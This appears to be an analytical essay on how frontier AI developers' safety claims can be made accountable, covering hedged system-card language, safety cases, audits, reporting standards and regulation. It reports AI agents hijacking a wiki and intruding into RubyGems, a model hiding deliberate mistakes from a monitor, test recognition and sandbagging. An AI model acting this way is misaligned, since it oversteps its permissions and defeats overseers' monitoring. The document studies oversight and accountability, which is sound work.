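Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says, "We want to be publicly accountable for the decisions we're making", but also that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of that information could help malicious people, and some, such as details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI told Reuters that it normally redacts confidential information from outside evaluators' reports, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic's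 2025 proposal for industry-wide transparency rules also allowed redactions in safety frameworks and system cards, according to MPost's *Anthropic Unveils AI Transparency Framework Focused On Public Safety* (2025).

The danger of misuse is the better reason for secrecy, because publishing a working jailbreak could cause the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent. Training methods are valuable mainly to competitors, but outsiders may need to know about them to judge a safety claim. For example, a good score would mean less if the developer had trained the model on material very similar to its safety tests, and readers who knew nothing about the training would not realise this. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that overlaps between trade secrets and evidence about risk can lead to arguments and redactions.

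An admission can still be useful without the evidence behind it. A customer who learns that a filter does not cover chemical weapons can act on that without seeing any test data, but someone judging whether the company tested the filter properly needs much more information.

### Whether punishing frankness reduces it

Defenders of open admission also worry that criticism can discourage it. If a company suffers more for admitting a problem than its competitor does for keeping quiet, both have a reason to disclose less. Karnofsky thinks people who work on safety frameworks have become somewhat afraid of making and admitting mistakes.

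Karnofsky's most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's old policy, which would have required the company to pause or slow development if it declared that a model had reached certain higher thresholds. He describes an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he expects its risk reports to be more honest now that an alarming conclusion no longer has such severe consequences for the company.

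This account deserves some weight because it is unflattering to his employer, but it also supports a policy change he had promoted for about a year. A sceptic could instead conclude that if employees feel pressure to find a model harmless whenever the alternative is expensive, that is a reason to let someone else judge.

Removing penalties also conflicts with Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires possible consequences. Aviation partly solves this problem by protecting pilots who report smaller mistakes while keeping them answerable for serious ones. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which is neither their employer nor the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

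The comparison with AI companies is loose. The aviation scheme protects individuals and depends on a regulator that can waive penalties. A company that voluntarily publishes a system card is reporting on itself to the public, and no independent body collects the reports and looks for patterns.

Bad publicity about a company's silence can also encourage disclosure. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring, and that OpenAI officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company then said it would develop criteria for reporting such activity, and it published its misalignment framework later that month. One case cannot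 show how companies usually react, but this one suggests that how criticism affects frankness depends partly on whether critics are harder on companies that admit problems or on those caught hiding them.

### Who decides what to admit

The main objection to this view is that the developer chooses which limits to admit. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that any OpenAI employee can flag a case under the new framework, but the company's internal process determines which cases it publishes. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. It has set no fixed timetable for complex cases, which could include some of the most serious.

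OpenAI has also acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. It says its first six misalignment reports do not cover every case it knows about or the full range of severity. If OpenAI has published nothing about a danger, readers cannot tell whether it found no problem or decided not to report one. This discretion over what to report is close to the freedom that Bovens says an accountable actor must not have.

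Defenders can reply that such choices become harder to hide as companies publish more. If OpenAI reports a straightforward case months late, critics can point to the deadline it set itself. Karnofsky expects outsiders to compare companies' risk reports, so a developer that ignores a danger its competitors discuss may have to explain why. He adds that the pressure will depend on how worried people are about AI. Outside reviewers can also help. METR can now publish its findings on Anthropic without a company veto and publicly question redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

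This reply is most convincing for problems that leave traces outside the company, as the hijacking of the German wiki did. A bad result in an internal test may leave no such traces, and the public will learn of it only if an employee speaks up, a reviewer has enough access to find it, or the company chooses to publish it.

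## The view that hedged claims let developers avoid accountability

Critics of qualified claims think a developer's admissions can protect it. Suppose a company writes that it cannot rule out that its new model would help someone attack a power grid. The company looks prudent if no attack happens, and can say it warned everybody if one does. It therefore benefits either way from a sentence that defenders such as Karnofsky hope outsiders will use against it.

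The developer also usually chooses the test threshold, runs the test and decides what the result means. A worrying result leads to stronger safeguards only if it counts as crossing the threshold. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that the companies racing to release AI products also decide whether those products are safe. Drug makers, by contrast, must run clinical trials under a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration. This objection applies to confident claims as much as to hedged ones, but hedging gives the developer more room to interpret its own results.

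Admitting a limitation can also shift responsibility to other people. If a business reads that a filter misses some attacks and buys the model anyway, the developer can argue that the business accepted the risk. This argument is partly fair. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that providers supply evidence of a system's capabilities and known limitations, while the organisations that deploy it justify using it in their own setting. But the argument doesn't cover people who lose their electricity in an attack, because they never read the system card or chose to buy the model.

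Long documents may add to the problem, because readers can mistake extensive testing for control over the danger. In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi (2026) warns that although detail makes uncertainty easier to inspect, it does not establish that a company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

### How auditors, officials and drug companies protect themselves

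Much of this argument is older than system cards. From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread beyond company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) traced this growth to political demands for accountability. An audit becomes a ritual when going through the procedure reassures people, whether or not the auditor learns much about the work itself.

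In *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to accountants, Power (2004) distinguished primary from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong. The secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power thought that professions, insurers and governments were giving increasing attention to secondary risk. University references for students, for example, had become so bland that employers were hiring consultants to look into applicants. He predicted that auditors' reports would settle into "defensive, uninformative wording".

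An AI developer's model may help an attacker, and the company may then be blamed. If the developer tells hospitals which attacks it did not test, they can prepare for those attacks. They cannot act on a general statement that no system is perfect, but the company can later quote it in its defense.

Power wanted a public culture in which experts could say openly that they might fail, and would not always be blamed for a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong. This is close to Karnofsky's worry about punishing frankness. Power also thought that defensive wording was rational for each organisation and that none had a reason to give it up alone, so appeals to a single developer's honesty probably won't achieve much.

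Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), studied how politicians and public officials avoid blame. In a review of the book, the political scientist Andrew Massey lists three kinds of strategy. Officials can influence how events are presented, for example by describing them favourably. They can arrange formal responsibilities so that the blame falls on others, or choose policies and procedures that are easier to defend if something goes wrong.

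AI developers can try to avoid blame in several ways. They can word their claims carefully, and they can shift some of the responsibility to customers by leaving them to decide whether a model suits their purpose. A company that follows its own safety framework step by step can also say after an accident that it followed the procedure. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish blame avoidance that anticipates trouble from blame avoidance that reacts to it. A caveat in a system card would be anticipatory, because the company writes it before anyone has accused it of anything.

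Hood does not think avoiding blame is always bad. Massey notes that fear of blame can also stop people from breaking rules that protect health and safety. Stronger safeguards are still an improvement even if a developer adopts them partly to protect its reputation.

In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, the sociologist Linsey McGoey (2012) argues that ignorance can help institutions deny liability after a crisis. Her case is the American licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. She suggests that in drug regulation, doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete to claim they knew the least about a drug's safety and effectiveness.

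An AI developer might be tempted to skip a test if a bad result would oblige it to add expensive safeguards. It would avoid the expense and could later say truthfully that it had not tested for the danger. Karnofsky's description of pressure inside Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities suggests a motive, but it does not show that any developer skipped a test for this reason.

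McGoey told New Humanist that strategic ignorance is hard to detect, and that nobody discovers the most successful examples. This makes the accusation hard to test. A critic who treats every gap in a system card as deliberate, and a lack of proof as a sign that the strategy worked, is making a claim that fits any outcome, which is also what critics object to in hedged safety claims.

### Why a failed test proves so little

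Uncertainty about AI models also has a technical cause. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that an evaluation can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. OpenAI's caveat that its Astra results are a lower bound would then apply to every capability evaluation.

One example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of memory error in software. When Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, known as scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A developer that relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model's hacking ability.

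If Barnett and Thiergart are right, a developer could truthfully write "we cannot rule out" after any test that its model failed. The phrase is informative about a particular model only if the developer also explains what would let it rule the danger out. Anthropic partly did this in 2025, when it judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below its threshold but could not conclude the same about Claude Opus 4.

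Their argument applies more strongly to unhedged claims, such as OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach its High threshold in cybersecurity, because a model's failure on tests is not enough to support them. A critic who wants developers to stop hedging may therefore be asking them to claim more than they know.

Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse by people, because testers need to find only what an attacker could find and may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. Even so, Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that existing evaluations were very likely to miss important dangers. They are more pessimistic about a model acting on its own, because it might deliberately do badly on the test or use abilities that testers never discovered.

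Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests. Three of these concern existing models:

- The testers have thought of all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous tasks they stand for.
- The testers have brought out the abilities that matter.

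Safety frameworks also assume that future models will show milder warning signs before they develop a dangerous ability, with enough time between the two for testers to notice. Barnett and Thiergart see no good way to establish this at present, because the warning signs and the ability could appear at the same time.

Critics can challenge a declared assumption more easily than a general caveat. For example, a developer might say it assumes a model cannot help make a weapon unless the model can answer certain questions about laboratory work. A biologist could then dispute this by describing a way to make the weapon without that knowledge.

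Barnett and Thiergart want outside experts to review the assumptions, and they suggest that regulators could stop development if a developer cannot justify them. This rule would be very demanding, since they also say that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified. It would give companies a reason to keep their assumptions vague if the proposal did not treat a missing list of assumptions the same as an inadequate one.

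### Five kinds of claim and the evidence they lack

Vagueness is only one reason outsiders cannot check a safety claim. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a proposal for a leading AI research conference, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) sort claims into five types and describe what developers typically leave out of each. Most of the paper's examples contain a definite figure or conclusion and no hedge.

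A *harmlessness evaluation* measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests. For example, a model might refuse 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard test. To check that figure, an outsider needs the prompts, the exact model version, the scoring rules and the method for judging each answer. Developers often withhold the prompts and the instructions given to the people who rate the answers, and don't explain how they chose their passing score. HarmBench's prompts are public, so withholding is a bigger problem when a company writes its own prompts.

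An *alignment reduction* claim says that training made bad behaviour less common, for instance that it cut toxic answers by 80% compared with the original model. The training in this example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, called the reward model, learns to imitate people's ratings and guides the first. To check the claim, outsiders would need the original model, the reward model, the training settings and the test procedure. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, developers almost never release the reward model or the test procedure. The percentage alone can also mislead, because a model that began with many toxic answers could improve by 80% and still produce more of them than a competitor's model.

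In a *red-team summary*, a developer reports what happened when people tried to make the model do something dangerous. In the example, an outside team found that the model did not increase what people could do with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond the threshold. Readers would need to know how the team worked, what its tests covered, and where the threshold was and why. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that developers almost never publish the team's protocol or the reasons for the threshold. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception, since it explains how the company chose a threshold for one biology test.

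*Controllability* claims concern whether a model follows its rules under pressure. An example is the claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants after training with Constitutional AI, a method that uses written principles. Checking this claim requires the jailbreaks, the principles, the scoring guide and the model version. Developers usually keep the jailbreaks secret and leave out the scoring guide. Even where keeping the jailbreaks secret is justified, the 99% figure is weak evidence of controllability if the variants were nearly identical.

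The last type is the *risk-card summary*, such as "Model poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation". To check this claim, an outsider would need to know the evaluation's scope, methods and scoring criteria, and the qualifications of the people who made the judgement. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that the methods are usually vague, that only the company's staff did the testing, and that nobody independent had access.

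They call the overall pattern an "evidential inversion", meaning that the more consequential a claim is, the less often outsiders can reproduce it. They give no count of the individual gaps, so "almost never" is their judgement, though they also draw on other groups' transparency scores.

The proposed remedy would link the strength of a claim to the evidence that others can examine. Researchers who cannot show sensitive evidence even to a confidential panel could keep it secret and still mention the result in a paper, but they could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release. The rule would cover only NeurIPS papers, however, and not the system cards that developers publish on their own websites.

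### Safetywashing

A company can also mislead people about safety with an accurate and reproducible score. The title of *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) refers to presenting improvements in a model's general abilities as progress on safety. This is almost the reverse of hedging, because the company claims too much.

They tested whether common safety benchmarks made this possible. For their main analysis, they put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability in a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the set of weights that best captured the differences between the models. The capability score of model *i* was (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ, and these scores accounted for about 71% of the variation.

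Ren and colleagues next compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that they counted as an alignment test, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so these two alignment tests measured much the same thing as tests of general ability.

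A safety gain can be real even when the correlation is high, since a more capable model may cause fewer accidents. The study also shows only that companies could use these benchmarks for safetywashing, not how often they did. The models it studied, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are long out of date. In addition, a high score on many of the tests in recent system cards is a reason for concern. Astra, for example, scored well at turning browser flaws into attacks, and OpenAI could hardly have presented that as progress on safety.

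### Which hedges are evasive

In ordinary science, a researcher who is less sure of the evidence should draw a weaker conclusion. Under Samadi's framework, a document scores lower if it turns uncertainty into reassurance. By that standard, what a developer does about its doubt matters more than how often it says "may" or "cannot".

Anthropic and OpenAI did extra work for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent because of their doubts, so it is difficult to call their wording evasive. The critics have a better case about Astra and the Critical threshold in biology, where OpenAI's doubts about its new tests led to no extra precaution. OpenAI did publish the scores, so outsiders can dispute its conclusion.

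Developers deserve more suspicion when they are vague about their own standards than when they are uncertain about the science. Meta could write down what it means by an "acceptable" risk, and OpenAI could write down how much worse it will let its monitoring get. Good standards may take time to develop, but more experiments would not settle either question.

It also matters how easily the company could have found the answer. Studying whether a model can help novices make a weapon is slow and difficult. Measuring contact between Codex agents working for the same user would probably have been easier for OpenAI, especially as it had already noticed the behaviour. McGoey's idea fits the Codex case better than the biology one, but not very well, because a company that wanted to avoid knowing about a problem would have little reason to disclose it.

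Admitting a danger can also weaken a company's defence later. McGoey describes a legal principle, informally called the "ostrich instruction", under which people cannot excuse their own illegal acts by saying that they deliberately avoided knowing about them. A company that has written that it cannot rule out a danger would find it even harder to plead ignorance, because it has put on record that it considered the possibility and released the model anyway. This has consequences for the company only if someone has the power to question it, so the critics are right that the admission is not enough.

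Critics can also choose their examples badly. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) notes the criticism that his earlier book tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect in question. Someone who collects only the emptiest sentences from system cards would make the same mistake. To find out how common evasive hedges are, researchers have to score whole documents from many developers, including the caveats that led a company to change its plans.

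## The view that claims need structured arguments and outside auditors

When a developer writes "we cannot rule out", readers learn its conclusion but usually cannot tell whether its reasoning was sound. Some researchers think such a statement becomes accountable once the developer explains how its evidence leads to its conclusion and someone independent checks the argument.

A safety case sets out the reasoning behind a safety claim, and an audit checks it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information will not be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor could examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others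 can rely on.

### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model for programming, on computers that hold the company's code. Its main claim is this: "During six months of internal use, this model is very unlikely to work against us without our noticing."

The top claim rests on smaller claims, called sub-claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to assess four suitable ones at OpenAI. These sub-claims concern "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Safety engineers call a doubt that would undo a claim a "defeater". The evidence and doubts in this table are hypothetical.

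| Sub-claim | Evidence the developer offers | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Staff searched the training tasks for any that rewarded the model for getting around a safeguard | The search missed a kind of task in which cheating paid |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Experts spent weeks trying to provoke it and failed | The model recognised the tests and behaved well because of that |
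| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring software read the records of its early work and flagged nothing serious | Some of the work went unrecorded |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Staff told the model to hide a plan, and the monitors found the plan in 95 of 100 trials | The model hides its reasoning better outside these trials |

Laying out the argument this way shows that some of the sub-claims depend on others. "The monitors flagged nothing" is good evidence only if the monitors can recognise subversion, so the third sub-claim depends on the fourth. The second may also depend on the fourth, if the experts used the same monitors to judge whether they had provoked anything. A system card could report all these results in separate chapters without mentioning the connection.

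GPT-6 Astra hid most of its deliberate mistakes from a monitor in OpenAI's experiments. In a safety case for Astra, that result would count against the fourth sub-claim, and OpenAI would have to explain what else supported the third.

A developer could also attach numbers. The chance of an unnoticed attempt is the chance that the model makes an attempt, multiplied by the chance that the monitors miss it:

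P(unnoticed attempt) = P(attempt) × P(missed, given an attempt)

If the developer puts the chance of an attempt at 1 in 100 and uses the 5% miss rate from its trials, the chance of an attempt that the monitors miss is 1 in 2,000. But staff staged those trials, and the monitors may miss more real attempts. If they would miss half, the chance rises to 1 in 200. The 1 in 100 is even less certain, because it comes mostly from judgement. When the developer states these numbers, a critic can say which one is wrong and why, which nobody can do if the developer only calls the risk "very low".

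The critic also no longer needs to wait for a disaster to reopen the case. Finding a week of unrecorded work would be enough. But the case covers only this model in this use, so the company would need a new argument if it retrained the model or sold it to customers.

### What OpenAI proposed for training

Among developers, OpenAI provides most of the evidence on this view because it published guidelines devoted to safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that standard "an aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

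The technical guidelines, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises them, would supply evidence for several of the example's sub-claims. Developers would clean their training data and penalise models that exploit the training environment. They would track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of test recognition that would block further progress. They would also hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders, because a model whose reasoning is graded can learn to write what scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful to monitors. Finally, they would store records of the model's actions in a form no one can alter.

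OpenAI would leave the judgement to people inside the company. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers would include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and incident response, which would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

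This would be accountability in Bovens's sense, since the managers running the training would have to explain themselves to colleagues who could stop the run, and their careers could suffer. Each reviewer would have a veto, so one unconvinced person could stop the run. But all the reviewers work for a company that loses time and money when a run stops, and the guidelines give outsiders no part in the decision. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models by staff or customers.

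According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to its next stage. An internal advisory group and a board committee "may" also examine these decisions. That week OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its work, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that their access was narrower than promised.

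### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check whether a company's safety claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm without being released, for instance if someone steals it.

The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much they can establish. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the company. Only at level 4 could they rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

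Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they equate with the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They recommend that the most advanced developers aim for level 2 in the near term, which would give auditors more access to private information and make them less reliant on the company's word. They do not think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

An auditor's conclusion at level 1 or 2 is therefore also qualified. It means roughly that the developer's statement holds up if the developer was honest about what the auditor could not check. That still improves on a developer's own caveat, because customers can see from the level how much checking took place and can compare two companies. But even meeting the goal for the most advanced developers would not rule out serious deception.

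A developer could deceive people by having auditors test one model and then releasing another. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, points out that outsiders currently cannot confirm which system a company's tests covered, or that the record of a test is complete. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, compares this with operating systems, whose makers can give each component a hash. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the hash. If a developer published the hash of the model it had tested, an auditor could later check that the released model was the same one, without the developer having to make the model public.

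The proposal also addresses several ways an audit can mislead. Findings would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held, since an update can make a conclusion outdated within days. Auditors would choose their own criteria instead of just confirming the company's results. They would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient firm. The company could correct factual errors in the report. Its board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full version, while the public might get only a redacted one.

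The paper has contributors from METR and Apollo Research, which already assess models for AI companies and would probably benefit from a larger market for audits. Its argument against letting companies check their own work doesn't depend on who makes it, but readers might want to hear from people with less at stake about how soon good audits will be possible. Developers also decide for themselves whether to be audited, unless a statute requires it.

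### What a report of a test should disclose

A reader who sees only the published report needs to know how the testing was done. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that testers justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations of their work. They should also disclose:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what changes would make the result out of date
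- how they ran the test and what the scores mean
- what access, time, computing power and money they had, and whether the model's safeguards were on
- how they were chosen and who paid them
- whether anybody independent reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

Testing time belongs on this list because a low rate of misbehaviour is weaker evidence after three days of testing, which is all Apollo had with Astra, than after three months.

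Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to early 2025, written by developers and outside testers. They scored each item from 0 to 2. The reports scored highest on limitations, averaging 1.30. Access and resources averaged 0.35, and integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid, averaged 0.15. The developers and testers who wrote these reports admitted a test's limits more readily than they explained the conditions under which it was run. Overall averages ranged from 0.22 for documents by Mistral and DeepSeek to 1.44 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 paper, and Google DeepMind's four documents varied widely.

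These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. A report that no one had reviewed could still earn full marks for review if it disclosed this and explained why. The sample is also too old to show how 2026 system cards would score.

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, is narrower and covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. A developer following it explains which threat a test is relevant to and what result would be worrying. The developer describes the questions and scoring, gives an example question, and identifies the model version and the active safeguards. It also reports how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities and how human experts did on the same test, or explains why there is no such comparison. Finally, it explains how the results led to its conclusion and what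 results would have led to a different one.

The last requirement is the most useful for accountability, because a developer that states in advance which score would change its conclusion can't easily explain away a bad result. OpenAI gave much of the other required information for its 60-question laboratory test of Astra, so a reader can dispute its method.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, take a different approach. Their system, which is separate from the similarly named EvalCards of 2025, doesn't wait for developers to complete a form. It collects published results automatically and traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, it traces a reported score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" to a particular part of a version called MATH-500. It then gives readers four kinds of signal:

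- whether the report includes the settings needed to repeat the test
- how completely the test is documented
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, along with known risks of the test
- whether different versions or sources of a score can be compared

Reuel and colleagues applied this to 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric. In paired reports by developers and outsiders, developers supplied 0.0% of these settings and outsiders supplied 16.6%. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party reported results. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

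The disagreements show that a single published score is a poor basis for a precise claim, and nearly all the results consist of one score. They don't show who was wrong, because two groups can get different scores by using different prompts. Most of the results also concern ordinary benchmarks, so the figures may not apply to tests of dangerous capabilities. The system also can't show what happened before publication, whereas an auditor with access to a company's records could check, for example, whether it changed its plan for a test halfway through.

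### Reasonable assurance in financial auditing

Financial auditors also make qualified claims. They give "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, and international auditing standards define this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Auditors check samples of transactions and can miss a fraud, especially if several managers work together to hide it. Their reports say explicitly that an audit is not a guarantee. (A "qualified opinion" is something else in auditing, and means that the auditor accepts the accounts except for a specified problem.)

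On its own, "reasonable assurance" is about as vague as "very low risk". Auditing standards give it meaning by specifying how to assess the risk of misstatement, what evidence to gather and what to record. They also define a misstatement as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. If a fraud comes to light, others can compare the auditor's working papers with those standards. The auditor can reply that no audit catches everything, but must still show that it did the required work.

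Audit firms can face consequences for inadequate work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and can fine them or bar them from this work. Congress created it in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Clients can also sue audit firms, and so can investors in some circumstances. Auditors do protect themselves with defensive wording, as Power expected, but this does not stop a regulator from examining their work.

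Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards. Without such a body, customers would have to judge for themselves which auditors were good.

The financial auditing model has known weaknesses. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts. Companies generally pay the firms that audit them, and Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to this arrangement. Auditors' liability can also be narrow. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors generally owed no duty of care to investors who relied on the accounts to buy shares. A hospital that relied on an audit of an AI model might have the same difficulty holding the auditor liable if someone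 later used the model to attack its computers.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

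Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the Nimrod's safety case had become a paper exercise. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the listed hazards open and gave its customer the misleading impression that it had finished the task. QinetiQ did not check the work properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

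This is a serious objection because the Nimrod had both the structured argument and the outside reviewer that supporters of this view ask for. AI developers could repeat the mistake. If a company has released ten models without a disaster, its staff may assume that the eleventh is safe too and gather evidence to fit that conclusion. They would then fill in every box in the table of sub-claims, perhaps without ever seriously looking for a defeater.

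Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter and easier to understand. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that people would think about what could go wrong. An AI developer could follow this advice by writing the column of doubts first. It could also give the job of finding doubts to people who gain nothing from the release.

The written safety case also helped after the crash, because its record of hazards and decisions allowed Haddon-Cave to trace what had gone wrong and criticise named people at BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the Ministry of Defence. A sentence in a system card calling the risk acceptable would give an inquiry much less to examine. But the Nimrod inquiry came three years after the deaths, so it is better evidence that safety cases help hold people accountable than that they prevent accidents.

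### Whether there is enough science to audit against

AI auditors have no rule for deciding whether a model is safe, whereas financial auditors can look up when a company may record a sale as revenue. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe.

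He criticizes a plan under which a developer must argue convincingly that its model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must stop development if outside auditors are unconvinced. He expects the auditors to rely on unprincipled judgement, under great commercial pressure to let development continue. Companies might then go on as before "with a stamp of approval", which he calls a sort of safetywashing. He also thinks that blocking deployment comes too late, like braking only when the car is near the cliff. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this concern because they apply during training. They would do less to address another danger he mentions, that criminals could steal a company's research methods and use them to build something harmful.

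Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model's failure on a test cannot prove that it lacks an ability, which supports Westover on the science. An independent auditor who runs the same test cannot prove it either.

An auditor can check many safety claims without solving it, though. The auditor could find out whether the company tested the version it released, whether it left out unfavourable runs, and whether it moved a threshold after seeing the score. These checks would expose a developer that misdescribed its own tests, but they would not establish that the model is safe. An auditor can also conclude that the evidence is insufficient. If Westover is right, a competent auditor should reach that conclusion about every sufficiently dangerous model, and the difficulty would be getting companies to accept it.

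Developers may also agree on common measures. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities and said developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. For common benchmarks, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations.

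An auditor could measure perplexity fairly easily if companies agreed on the text to use. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so at most the auditor could use it to determine when a developer owes new evidence of safety. The auditor would still have to judge whether that evidence was good enough, using the same immature science as the developer.

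## The view that only legal duties make claims accountable

An outside auditor can examine an AI company only if the company agrees or the law requires it. People who want binding rules make the same point about safety claims in general. A developer that publishes a system card voluntarily can leave out an awkward result next time, or stop publishing, and nobody is entitled to an explanation. They argue that a claim becomes accountable only when the law requires the developer to be truthful, gives someone the power to question the claim and penalizes violations.

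New York's legislators reasoned similarly in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. They acknowledged that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all developers give the public consistent and sufficient information, and concluded that disclosure had to be mandatory.

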